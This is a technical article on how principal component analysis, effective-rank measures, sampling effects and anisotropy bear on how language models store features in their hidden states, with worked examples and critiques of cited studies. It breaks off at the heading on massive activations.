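# Low-rank structure and sparsity in language models: what principal component analysis shows about how features are stored

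## The vectors and matrices inside a language model, and what PCA computes

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It turns each piece into a long vector of numbers, changes that vector step by step with large matrices, and then scores every candidate for the next piece. Principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method Karl Pearson introduced in 1901, finds the directions in which a set of vectors spreads out most. People have applied it to neural networks for decades. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, recounts that Elman used PCA in 1991 to trace the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word.

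The vectors inside a language model can be simpler than their number of entries suggests in two ways, low rank and sparsity. Vectors have low rank when they all lie in the span of a few shared directions. They have a sparse description when each one is a sum of a few directions from a large set, and different vectors use different directions. PCA detects low rank, but it is much less obvious whether it reveals anything about sparse structure, and so about how a model stores the properties of a text.

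### From a token to the logits

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token in the token embedding matrix, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls $W_E$. This matrix has one row of $d$ numbers for each token in the vocabulary. For the last token of the prompt "The cat sat on the", the model looks up the row for "the". In LLaMa-7B, a model from Meta, $d$ is 4,096. GPT-2, an older model from OpenAI, also adds a learned vector for the token's position, while LLaMa handles position inside its attention step.

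That row is the starting value of the residual stream, the running sum that every later layer reads from and adds to. A transformer layer contains an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block). For the token at position $i$, layer $l$ does this:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

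The vector $x_i^l$ is the hidden state of that token at that layer.

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Each attention head multiplies the hidden state $x_i$ at the current position by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, multiplies the hidden states $x_j$ at this and all earlier positions by $W_K$ to get keys, and turns the inner products of query and keys into weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one. It then adds $\sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$ to the residual stream. $W_V$ maps $d$ numbers to a smaller head size $d_h$ and $W_O$ maps them back to $d$, so the architecture limits the $d \times d$ matrix $W_V W_O$ to rank at most $d_h$, whatever the model learns.

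The MLP works on one position at a time. It computes $g(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$, where $g$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The outputs of $g$ are the neuron activations. Each one multiplies a fixed row of $W_{\text{out}}$, so the MLP's output is already a weighted sum of fixed directions.

The model also normalises the input to each block. LayerNorm, the common version, subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates, rescales the result to a fixed length, then applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 skips the subtraction. PCA also includes a step called centring, but it subtracts the average of many vectors rather than the average of one vector's coordinates.

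After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column per vocabulary token. This gives one score per token, called a logit, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Ferrando and colleagues show that, because the final hidden state is a sum, each head and each MLP adds its own term to the logits if the last normalisation is held fixed.

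The steps above include all the objects whose spectra researchers study. The embedding and unembedding matrices hold one vector per token in the vocabulary, and the weight matrices inside the layers map one vector to another. Activations are separate vectors until someone collects them into a matrix. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) ran 64 book passages of 2,048 tokens each through LLaMa-7B and recorded vectors at six points in every layer: after each normalisation, at the output of the attention block and of the MLP, and in the residual stream after each addition. The vectors from one point in one layer form a matrix with 131,072 rows and 4,096 columns. Logits can be collected in the same way, with one row per token of text and one column per vocabulary entry. That matrix has rank at most $d$, because it is the product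 of the hidden states and $W_U$.

### Singular values, covariance and centring

Any matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns has a singular value decomposition (SVD),

$$X = U\Sigma V^\top = \sum_j \sigma_j\, u_j v_j^\top,$$

in which the $u_j$ are orthonormal, the $v_j$ are orthonormal, and the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$ come in descending order. The rank of $X$ is the number of singular values above zero. If the rows of $X$ are data points, $v_j$ is a direction in the space of the data and $\sigma_j^2$ is the sum of the squared projections of all points onto it. For a weight matrix, which has no data points, the same decomposition describes a map: an input along $u_j$ comes out along $v_j$, stretched by the factor $\sigma_j$.

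PCA starts by subtracting the mean vector $\bar{x}$ from every row, which gives the centred matrix $\bar{X}$. The covariance matrix is $C = \bar{X}^\top\bar{X}/(n-1)$. Its eigenvectors are the principal components, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its component. Substituting the SVD $\bar{X} = U\Sigma V^\top$ gives $\bar{X}^\top\bar{X} = V\Sigma^2V^\top$, so the principal components are the right singular vectors of the centred matrix, and the eigenvalues are $\sigma_j^2/(n-1)$. People usually run the SVD because it avoids building $C$. *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (Kim and You, 2023) notes that the covariance matrix alone takes 18.6 GB at 50,000 dimensions. The SVD gives the principal components only if the data has been centred, which covariance software does automatically and SVD software does not.

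A small example shows how much can hang on this. Take four points, $(5,1)$, $(1,5)$, $(4,4)$ and $(2,2)$. Their mean is $(3,3)$, and subtracting it leaves $(2,-2)$, $(-2,2)$, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Multiplying out,

$$\bar{X}^\top\bar{X} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & -6 \\ -6 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix sends $(1,-1)$ to $(16,-16)$ and $(1,1)$ to $(4,4)$, so its eigenvalues are 16 and 4. PC1 is the direction $(1,-1)$, which accounts for 16/20, or 80%, of the variance. (Dividing by $n-1 = 3$ changes the eigenvalues but not their shares of the total.) The singular values are 4 and 2, so PC1's share of their sum is 4/6, or 67%. A percentage quoted from a spectrum is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it was computed from eigenvalues or singular values.

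Now skip the centring:

$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 46 & 30 \\ 30 & 46 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalue for $(1,1)$ is now 76, and the one for $(1,-1)$ is still 16. The top direction is now $(1,1)$, with 83% of the total, and $(1,-1)$, which held most of the variance, has dropped to 17%, although the points have not moved relative to each other. The extra 72 comes from the last term of the identity $X^\top X = \bar{X}^\top\bar{X} + n\,\bar{x}\bar{x}^\top$, which adds the mean's outer product once for every point. The mean here points along $(1,1)$, so this term raises only that direction's eigenvalue.

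The first uncentred direction is not always close to the mean. Kim and You prove that it must be when the squared length of the mean is large enough compared with $1/n$ times the gap between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $\bar{X}^\top\bar{X}$. They add that more data makes this condition easier to meet, which looks doubtful because those eigenvalues are sums over the $n$ points and grow with $n$. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014) gives another lower bound on the overlap between the first uncentred direction and the mean. If that direction is the mean and little variance remains along it, centring moves the later directions up one place, so the second uncentred direction becomes PC1. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) reports that real data often come close to this case.

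Researchers do not always centre hidden states before running PCA. Ning and colleagues leave them uncentred so that the origin keeps its place in their plots. This is reasonable for a picture, but the first axis may then largely reflect the average position of the hidden states, and a reader who takes it for the main way tokens differ could be badly wrong.

### What the best approximation guarantees

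The standard justification for keeping only the top components is the Eckart–Young theorem. Keeping the first $k$ terms of the SVD gives a matrix as close to the original as any matrix of rank $k$ can be, where closeness is measured by the sum of squared differences over all entries. The remaining error is the sum of the squared singular values of the discarded terms.

In the centred example with $k = 1$, the points $(5,1)$ and $(1,5)$ are reproduced exactly, while $(4,4)$ and $(2,2)$ are both mapped to $(3,3)$. The total squared error is 4, which equals the discarded eigenvalue, and no other line gives a smaller error. But if the model's next word depended on whether a hidden state was at $(4,4)$ or $(2,2)$, this approximation would lose that distinction. The Eckart–Young theorem concerns only squared error, not what the numbers mean or how later layers use them.

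### Features and the linear representation hypothesis

Researchers use the word "feature" in more than one way. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a function from texts to numbers, such as whether the text is a question or whether it is about dogs. A feature in this sense exists whether or not any model represents it. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in a model's activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. To separate the property from its representation, one can use "feature" for a property of the input that the model represents, and "feature direction" for the direction in activation space along which the model writes it.

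That there are such directions is the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022. In symbols, a hidden state is approximately

$$x \approx \sum_i z_i\, a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and the number $z_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the 2022 formulation, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that it had run two claims together. One claim is that features are one-dimensional, so that a single direction and a single strength suffice for each. The other is that features add: the vector for two features at once is the sum of their separate vectors, and a stronger feature is a longer version of the same vector. Olah considers addition the more important of the two. If some features need a plane instead of a line, most existing methods carry over with small changes, whereas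 a failure of addition would reopen basic questions such as how to think about weights.

The distinction helps with the best-known awkward cases. Models appear to place the days of the week on a circle, which a single direction cannot hold, but a circle in a plane can still add to everything else in the residual stream. (Even the circle may be less awkward than it looks, since *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that such shapes can emerge from one-dimensional features.)

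How far the linear representation hypothesis holds depends on how it is stated. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and argue that many of them rely on a version too loose to test. The claim that all features are linear has counterexamples, while the claim that some are can hardly fail, because any nonlinear feature can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues want each claim to name its model, layer, feature and dataset. Experiments on a model trained on records of the board game Othello show why naming the feature matters. Linear probes (linear classifiers trained on hidden states) could tell white stones from black only 62–75% of the time. Accuracy reached 99% when the probes instead distinguished "my stone" from "your stone", so the model did represent the board linearly,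 but by player rather than by colour.

The direction along which a model writes a feature can also differ from the direction used to read it. Suppose a model writes "cat" along $(1,0)$ and "happy" along $(1,1)$. Projecting onto $(1,0)$ to measure "cat" would also pick up "happy". The probe $(1,-1)$ measures "cat" perfectly, since its inner product is 1 with the "cat" direction and 0 with the "happy" direction. Garg and colleagues therefore distinguish linear representation, which concerns how features enter the sum, from linear accessibility, which concerns whether a linear probe can recover them. Even a successful probe has limits, because a classifier can separate the values of a concept that has no consistent direction one could use to manipulate it (*Do vision models know that three is three?*, 2026).

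### Sparse codes and sparse autoencoders

A sparse code adds a restriction to the sum. It describes each vector as

$$x \approx \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i, \qquad \text{with only a few } z_i \text{ different from zero,}$$

where the directions $d_1,\dots,d_m$ form a dictionary that is usually much larger than $d$. The idea fits language, because any one passage touches only a tiny fraction of the things a text could be about. It also fits the superposition hypothesis, on which models store more features than they have dimensions. PCA with $k$ components uses the same $k$ directions for every vector, and by Eckart–Young no other fixed set of $k$ does better on squared error. A sparse code can beat it with equally few active terms only by choosing different directions for different vectors.

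A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a dictionary from a model's activations. Its encoder computes the coefficients, $z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}})$, where $\sigma$ is a function that sets many of them to zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = \sum_i z_i d_i$. Training minimises the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ plus a penalty on the sum of the $|z_i|$. Some SAEs keep only the $k$ largest coefficients instead of using the penalty. One score is variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the total squared error to the total squared distance of the activations from their mean. Another is how much worse the model's next-token predictions get when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$. An SAE may score well on the first and poorly on the second if it rebuilds nearly all the variance but loses a small component on which the predictions depend.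 Good scores on both would not show that the dictionary entries are the model's own features. Barez and colleagues report that retraining an SAE on the same data from a different random start often recovers fewer than half of its entries.

### From a spectrum to a feature

The four-point example can also show why a spectrum leaves the features open. Imagine two uncorrelated features, each of variance 1, which a model writes along $(1,-3)$ and $(3,-1)$. The covariance of the resulting cloud is

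$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -3 \\ -3 & 9 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 9 & -3 \\ -3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & -6 \\ -6 & 10 \end{pmatrix},$$

the same matrix as before. PCA returns $(1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$, and neither is a feature direction. It could not have done otherwise, because its components must be orthogonal and the two feature directions have a cosine of 0.6. Nor could a cleverer reading of the eigenvalues help, since a model with features along $(1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$ would produce an identical covariance.

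In the benchmarks that Barez and colleagues review, PCA did worse than most other methods, including SAEs, at detecting concepts and steering a model's behaviour, though it beat SAEs in some tests of locating where a model stores a variable. Olah warns that the principal components of a curved feature after the first few may look like noise but be essential to the feature's geometry.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish between forming a representation and using it. A probe can show that a hidden state contains a property in linear form, but showing that later layers use the property requires an intervention, such as changing the hidden state along a direction and watching the output. A spectrum shows less than a probe does, because it is computed without reference to any property of the text. It describes a cloud of vectors, whereas a feature is something the model represents and uses, so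 for each measured spectrum we have to ask what further argument would connect it to features.

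## Counting the dimensions a representation uses

A spectrum has as many entries as a hidden state has coordinates, so researchers usually summarize it with one number, the count of dimensions that the vectors use. One such count is the rank, the number of singular values above zero, but for hidden states it is almost always as large as the matrix allows. A singular value is exactly zero only if every vector has no component along some direction, and one odd token or a rounding error can prevent that. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics in Low-Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran scientific abstracts through 11 open models and found that all the singular values were positive. When the rank is lower than the matrix allows, the architecture is usually the reason, as with an attention head's matrix $W_V W_O$. The subtraction inside LayerNorm also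 removes one dimension from its output.

Numerical software therefore treats small singular values as zero. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical cutoff for 32-bit numbers, which is $10^{-7}$ times the largest singular value times the length of the matrix's longer side. For the LLaMa-7B matrices of 131,072 rows that Ning and colleagues collected, the cutoff would be 1.3% of the largest singular value. This makes the count depend on the top direction. If that direction were stretched tenfold, others might drop out of the count without having changed.

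### Measures of effective dimension

The usual substitutes start from the share of the variance along each principal component, $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix in descending order. The simplest is the number of components that together hold 90% of the variance:

$$k_{90} = \min\{k : p_1 + \dots + p_k \ge 0.9\}.$$

The stable rank divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest of them. The participation ratio divides the squared sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their squares. Both are simple functions of the shares:

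$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{1}{p_1}, \qquad \text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

The stable rank also works for weight matrices, which have singular values but no data points. *Logic Before Language* (2026) uses it to check whether a few directions dominate a model's learned weights.

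The effective rank is the exponential of an entropy, and it comes in two versions:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big) \quad\text{on eigenvalues}, \qquad \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Big) \quad\text{on singular values, with } q_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

Garrido and colleagues apply the formula to singular values and credit it to a 2007 paper by Roy and Vetterli. They call the measure RankMe and propose it for judging image models without labelled data. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) keeps the name but applies the formula to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and *Logic Before Language* follows this version. The two versions can give values that differ by a factor of more than ten.

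If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the stable rank, the participation ratio and both effective ranks all equal $D$, so people read them as counts of dimensions. The last linear measure describes how fast the variance falls from one component to the next, rather than counting dimensions. Li and colleagues find that the eigenvalues of language-model activations roughly follow a power law, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, and report the exponent $\alpha$, which is larger when the variance falls faster.

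### A worked spectrum

Suppose hidden states have 1,000 dimensions, and their covariance matrix has one eigenvalue of 999 and 999 eigenvalues of 1. The total variance is 1,998, and the first principal component accounts for half of it.

The stable rank is $1998/999 = 2$. The participation ratio is

$$\frac{1998^2}{999^2 + 999} = \frac{3{,}992{,}004}{999{,}000} \approx 4.0.$$

When the effective rank is computed from the eigenvalues, the first share is $1/2$ and the others, each $1/1998$, together make up the remaining $1/2$. The entropy is $\tfrac12 \ln 2 + \tfrac12 \ln 1998 = \tfrac12 \ln 3996$, so the effective rank is $\sqrt{3996} \approx 63$.

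The 90% count is the number of components needed to reach $0.9 \times 1998 = 1798.2$. PC1 contributes 999 and each further component contributes 1, so 800 more are needed, for a total of 801.

To compute the effective rank from singular values, we first take the square roots of the eigenvalues. The top singular value is 31.6 and the others are 1, so the total is 1,030.6. The top direction's share falls from 50% to 3.1%. The entropy is about 6.832, and its exponential, the effective rank, is about 927.

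So the same cloud has 2, 4, 63, 801 or 927 dimensions, depending on how we count them. For comparison, a second cloud also has 1,000 dimensions, but its eigenvalues are $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots, \tfrac1{1000}$, a power law with exponent 1.

| Measure | One dominant direction | Power law, $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 2 | 7.5 |
| Participation ratio | 4 | 34 |
| Effective rank, eigenvalues | 63 | 180 |
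| Components for 90% of variance | 801 | 473 |
| Effective rank, singular values | 927 | 787 |

The choice of measure even affects which cloud has more dimensions. The power-law cloud has more by the first three measures and fewer by the last two.

The measures differ in how much weight they give the tail of the spectrum. The stable rank depends only on the largest eigenvalue's share of the variance. The participation ratio squares the shares, so small ones count for little unless there are a great many of them. The eigenvalue effective rank uses the entropy of the shares, which gives small ones more weight, and the singular-value effective rank takes square roots first, which gives them more still. For any spectrum, the order from smallest to largest is therefore stable rank, participation ratio, eigenvalue effective rank and singular-value effective rank, though some may be equal. The 90%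 count has no fixed place in this order. It can be large because of a long tail of tiny eigenvalues, and it can jump when a small change in the top direction moves the 90% mark.

A single dominant direction has little effect on the power-law exponent. A least-squares fit to the first spectrum on logarithmic axes gives an exponent of 0.04, or exactly 0 if the fit excludes PC1. The exponent therefore describes the tail, and it describes the whole spectrum poorly when, as here, the spectrum doesn't follow a power law.

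In the first cloud, the top 4 components hold 50% of the variance, and in the second, the top 34 hold 55%. Both shares are below the rule of thumb in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025), which repeats an earlier finding that the top $k$ components typically hold 70–80% of the variance when the participation ratio is $k$.

The measures can still be useful for comparisons in which everything else stays fixed. Li and colleagues tracked the eigenvalue effective rank and the exponent at the last token during the training of OLMo and Pythia, two families of open models with public checkpoints. The effective rank fell sharply during the first steps, then grew two- to threefold, then shrank again, while the training loss fell almost steadily. Such changes are informative even if nobody can say what a single value, such as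 an effective rank of 63, means by itself.

### Curved sets and intrinsic dimension

All the measures so far are linear: they describe how a cloud spreads over straight directions. A curved set can spread over many directions and still need very few numbers to describe it. Take the curve

$$x(t) = (\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t, \dots, \cos 500t, \sin 500t).$$

If $t$ is uniform over a full turn, every coordinate has mean 0 and variance ½, and no two coordinates are correlated, so all 1,000 eigenvalues are equal. The participation ratio and both effective ranks are therefore 1,000. But the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways to move within the set near a point, is 1, because $t$ alone determines the whole vector.

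Estimators of intrinsic dimension use each point's close neighbours. The popular TwoNN estimator compares the distance to a point's nearest neighbour with the distance to its second nearest. On a curve, the second is often much farther away, whereas in a high-dimensional set the two distances are nearly the same. Noise makes this comparison unreliable because it dominates at very short range and fills every direction. Chun and colleagues tried TwoNN on synthetic data with added noise and found that it greatly overestimated the true dimension. They proposed instead a corrected participation ratio of the points inside a small ball, which approached the true dimension as the ball shrank.

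A single curved feature could extend across many linear directions, so a high linear dimension does not show that a model stores many independent properties. For the same reason, a few straight directions may not be enough to capture a representation with a low intrinsic dimension.

### The state of a single-layer model

Wang (2026), in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, trained a model that makes the linear measures easy to compare. It replaces the stack of layers with one recurrent block, which updates a single state vector of 2,496 numbers at every token. The model has 130 million parameters and predicts text somewhat worse than a 12-layer transformer of the same size (perplexity 18.06 against 16.05, where lower is better). Wang ran PCA on about 16,000 of its state vectors.

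The stable rank is 40 and the participation ratio is 398. Reaching 90% of the variance takes 1,131 components, and 99% takes 2,099. As shares of the width, these four figures are 1.6%, 16%, 45% and 84%. Wang reasonably reads them as evidence that the content of the state has not collapsed onto a small subspace, but the further description of the coordinates as nearly independent is more doubtful. The correlation between two coordinates averages only 0.027 in absolute value, but each coordinate has 2,495 others to correlate with. If all coordinates had equal variance, correlations of that size would limit the participation ratio to about 885.

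Wang's figures also show how much centring matters. The typical state vector has length 132, and the mean of all the states has length 107. (Wang gives the ratio as 58%, but these lengths make it 81%. The larger figure also fits Wang's observation that the cosine between states far apart in a text settles near 0.65, about $107^2/132^2$.) The mean thus accounts for roughly 65% of the average squared length. Without centring, the top direction would hold at least that share and the stable rank could not exceed about 1.5, so a reported stable rank of 40 can only come from centred data.

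Even a stable rank of 40 may be a poor measure of the cloud's overall shape, because a single coordinate can keep the stable rank low. The most variable coordinate has a standard deviation of 11.3, which is enough to limit the stable rank to about 47. The model also comes from a single training run, and Wang did not test how its predictions change when the mean direction is removed.

### What sampling does to a spectrum

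Centred vectors sum to zero, so any one of them is minus the sum of the others. It follows that $n$ centred points span at most $n-1$ dimensions, however many the model uses. Short of that limit the bias is less obvious. For centred vectors of roughly equal length, the participation ratio is one divided by the average squared cosine over all pairs. In a sample of $n$ vectors, a fraction $1/n$ of the pairs match a vector with itself, and those cosines are 1. This adds about $1/n$ to the average:

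$$\frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{sample}}} \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{true}}}.$$

For brain recordings that capture only some of the neurons, Chun and colleagues derive a version with one more term. They remove the bias by averaging only over pairs of different inputs.

They tested the correction on Llama 3, with 483 sentences in each of nine languages and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. When they kept a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary participation ratio came out far too low, while the corrected one stayed close to its value for the full set. If the true value were 50, the ordinary ratio would be about 24 with 48 sentences and 45 with all 483, according to the formula. For Wang's 16,000 states the correction is small, from 398 to about 408, though neighbouring states in a text are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than 16,000.

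Sampling also changes the shape of a spectrum. Imagine $n$ vectors of pure noise whose $d$ coordinates are independent with variance $\sigma^2$. Every true eigenvalue is $\sigma^2$, and a plot of the spectrum ought to be flat. The eigenvalues of the sample covariance spread out instead, and when $n$ and $d$ are large the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts how far. They fill the interval between

$$\lambda_- = \sigma^2\left(1 - \sqrt{d/n}\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda_+ = \sigma^2\left(1 + \sqrt{d/n}\right)^2,$$

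with density

$$f(x) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - x)(x - \lambda_-)}}{2\pi\sigma^2 (d/n)\, x}$$

if $n \ge d$. With fewer vectors than dimensions, a fraction $1 - n/d$ of the eigenvalues are also exactly zero. Even with four times as many vectors as dimensions, the edges are $0.25\sigma^2$ and $2.25\sigma^2$, so the top component of pure noise has nine times the variance of the bottom one. A declining spectrum is therefore no evidence of structure until someone has compared it with this baseline. Wang's state passes easily: noise of the same width and sample size would have a stable rank near 1,280 and a participation ratio near 2,160, against the measured 40 and 398.

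In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) ran PCA on the 1,200 nearest neighbours of individual token embeddings in GPT2-medium, which has 1,024 dimensions, and counted the components needed for 95% of the variance. The counts ranged from 508 to 635 in a sample of tokens, and they concluded that the embeddings lie on a lower-dimensional manifold. But their baseline of random Gaussian points gave 611. With 1,200 points in 1,024 dimensions, the Marchenko–Pastur edges are $0.006\sigma^2$ and $3.7\sigma^2$, so noise also produces counts well below 1,024. Still, tokens below the baseline, such as "police" at 577, tended to have neighbours with related meanings, while tokens above it, such as the fragment "oit" at 635, did not.

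Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, report that the effective rank of MLP activations, as a fraction of their width, is lower in larger models. They take this as a sign of greater redundancy. They may well be right, but with a fixed number of tokens, this fraction would fall somewhat in wider models even if the activations were noise.

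### Do topics occupy low-dimensional subspaces?

Saglam and colleagues claim that high-level meaning, such as whether a text is about physics or biology, lies in low-dimensional linear subspaces. They took abstracts from six scientific fields, recorded the hidden state at the last token, just before the model would generate a reply, and found that 90% of the variance often lay in under 10% of the dimensions. They also fitted a linear classifier to each pair of fields and tested whether it could separate them without error.

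The sample sizes are adequate. Each field has between 14,560 and 20,000 abstracts, and the models' widths run from 768 to 5,120, so even the worst case has nearly three abstracts per dimension. In pure noise, no component's variance can exceed the upper Marchenko–Pastur edge, which sets a minimum number of components that noise would need to reach the variance threshold. For 20,000 abstracts in 5,120 dimensions, that minimum is about 40% of the width, far above a count of under 10%.

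The separability result passes a similar check. A hyperplane can separate almost any labelling of $n$ points if $n$ is no larger than $d+1$, but separating random labels becomes unlikely once $n$ passes about $2d$. Saglam and colleagues dropped two fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts for this reason. The remaining pairs have at least 31,000 abstracts, about six times the largest width, so perfect separation is a real finding. They report it for all 15 pairs in Mistral-24B and Llama 3.1-8B. In the two smallest GPT-2 models, no pair was perfectly separable, although average accuracy was still around 97%. Some of that difference may come from width, since a wider hidden state gives the classifier more dimensions in which to separate the points.

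These two measurements seem to give only weak support for the claim in the paper's title. The classifier used the full hidden state, so its hyperplane may rely on directions outside the top components, in the last 10% of the variance. Showing that the topic information lies in the top components would require projecting the hidden states onto them and separating the fields again. Even if a few components explain 90% of the variance in physics abstracts, physics may not have its own subspace, because abstracts on any subject, or on all subjects mixed, might need a similar number of components along much the same directions.

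Centring could also matter, because Saglam and colleagues describe their components through the SVD of the data matrix and may not have subtracted the mean first. In Wang's model, leaving the mean in would reduce the number of components needed to reach 90% to roughly the number that hold 71% of the centred variance.

Saglam and colleagues note that the smaller components are not necessarily redundant. They found that abstracts scoring high on these components used vocabulary from particular subfields, such as condensed matter or particle physics. Their intervention, which added the difference between two group means to a hidden state, moved models between plain answers and step-by-step reasoning, not between topics. Their spectra support the claim that last-token states for abstracts in one field vary very unevenly across directions, but don't establish whether those directions encode the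 field.

### What a reported dimension must state

Two figures for the dimension of hidden states are comparable only if both come with these details:

- Centring, and of which kind. Chun and colleagues point out that subtracting each coordinate's mean over inputs and subtracting each input's mean over coordinates generally lead to different dimensions.
- The tokens left out. In a passage of 2,048 tokens, one token whose vector is a hundred times as long as the others holds about 83% of the total squared length.
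- The measure, including any threshold and whether it uses eigenvalues or singular values. Reports of one residual stream that is nearly rank one and of another at about 90% effective rank may owe much of their difference to this choice.
- The sample size next to the width, and how many separate texts the vectors come from.
- The layer, and the point within it. Chun and colleagues found that the participation ratio in Llama 3 rises towards the middle layers and then falls, whereas Saglam and colleagues describe Llama models as most compressed in the middle. They used different measures on different texts, so both could be right.

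## Anisotropy: why one direction can hold most of the variance

A set of vectors is anisotropic if it spreads unevenly over directions. Researchers measure this by the mean cosine between randomly chosen pairs or by the top component's share. The mean cosine is close to zero when the vectors scatter evenly around the origin, and close to one when they all point the same way. The top component's share is the largest squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values or, after centring, PC1's share of the variance. The same hidden states can score very high on one measure and near zero on the other, so calling a model anisotropic is ambiguous without specifying the measure.

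### Rogue dimensions

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) starts from Kawin Ethayarajh's 2019 finding that the hidden states of randomly chosen words have high cosine similarity. In the last layer of GPT-2, any two words were almost perfectly similar, and in late layers two uses of the same word were barely more alike than two unrelated words. The hidden states seemed to lie in a narrow cone, with little room for differences in meaning.

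But a cosine is a sum over coordinates,

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

so one can ask how much each coordinate adds. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens, for four models with 768 coordinates. If all coordinates counted equally, each would contribute 0.13% of the mean cosine. In layer 11 of XLNet, where the mean cosine was 0.98, a single coordinate contributed 99.6%. In the last layer of GPT-2, three coordinates contributed 97% of a mean cosine of 0.885. For comparison, no coordinate contributed more than about 3% in Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one vector regardless of context. Timkey and van Schijndel call the dominant coordinates rogue dimensions.

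In XLNet's last layer, the rogue coordinate averages 180, while the others average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The square of 180 is 32,400, and the squares of the other 767 coordinates add up to about 460. The rogue coordinate therefore accounts for nearly 99% of a typical vector's squared length.

If such a coordinate were large but constant, it would raise every cosine by much the same amount and leave the ranking of pairs intact. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by removing the top coordinates, recomputing the cosines, and measuring how much of the variance in the original cosines the new ones explained. With one coordinate removed, the new cosines explained 3% of the variance in XLNet's last layer, 5% in layer 11 of BERT, and 82% in GPT-2's last layer. Removing three coordinates lowered the GPT-2 figure to 23%. So in these layers even the differences between cosines came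 mostly from a few coordinates. Standardising the hidden states, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, brought the cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity. The hidden states did lie in a narrow cone, but the cone lay along a few axes and reflected very little of the other 760 or so coordinates.

### Three causes and how to tell them apart

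A dominant direction can come from a nonzero mean, from a few outlier coordinates, or from a few outlier tokens. Suppose hidden states have 1,000 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so that a typical squared length is 1,000. Now make one of these changes:

- Add the same vector, of squared length 3,000, to every hidden state.
- Raise the variance of one coordinate from 1 to 3,000.
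- Replace one hidden state in a hundred with a vector of length 545, always in the same direction.

With these sizes, the top direction holds 75% of the total squared length in every case, but the other measures vary greatly.

| Change | Mean cosine | Top share, uncentred | Top share, centred | Centred, without the longest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mean | 0.75 | 75% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Outlier coordinate | 0 | 75% | 75% | 74% |
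| Outlier tokens | 0.0001 | 75% | 75% | 0.1% |

Centring removes a shared mean but has almost no effect on outlier tokens. The long vectors pull the overall mean towards them, but its length is still only 5.45. Subtracting it reduces the average squared length along that direction by about 30 from 2,970, or 1%. Outlier tokens also barely affect the mean cosine, because both vectors in a random pair are long only once in 10,000 pairs.

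Real hidden states can mix these causes. Wang's single-layer model is close to the case of a shared mean. XLNet's rogue coordinate has a huge mean, but it also varies enough to drive the differences between cosine similarities. In most of the large models studied today, the main cause seems to be a few coordinates that become enormous at a few tokens.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

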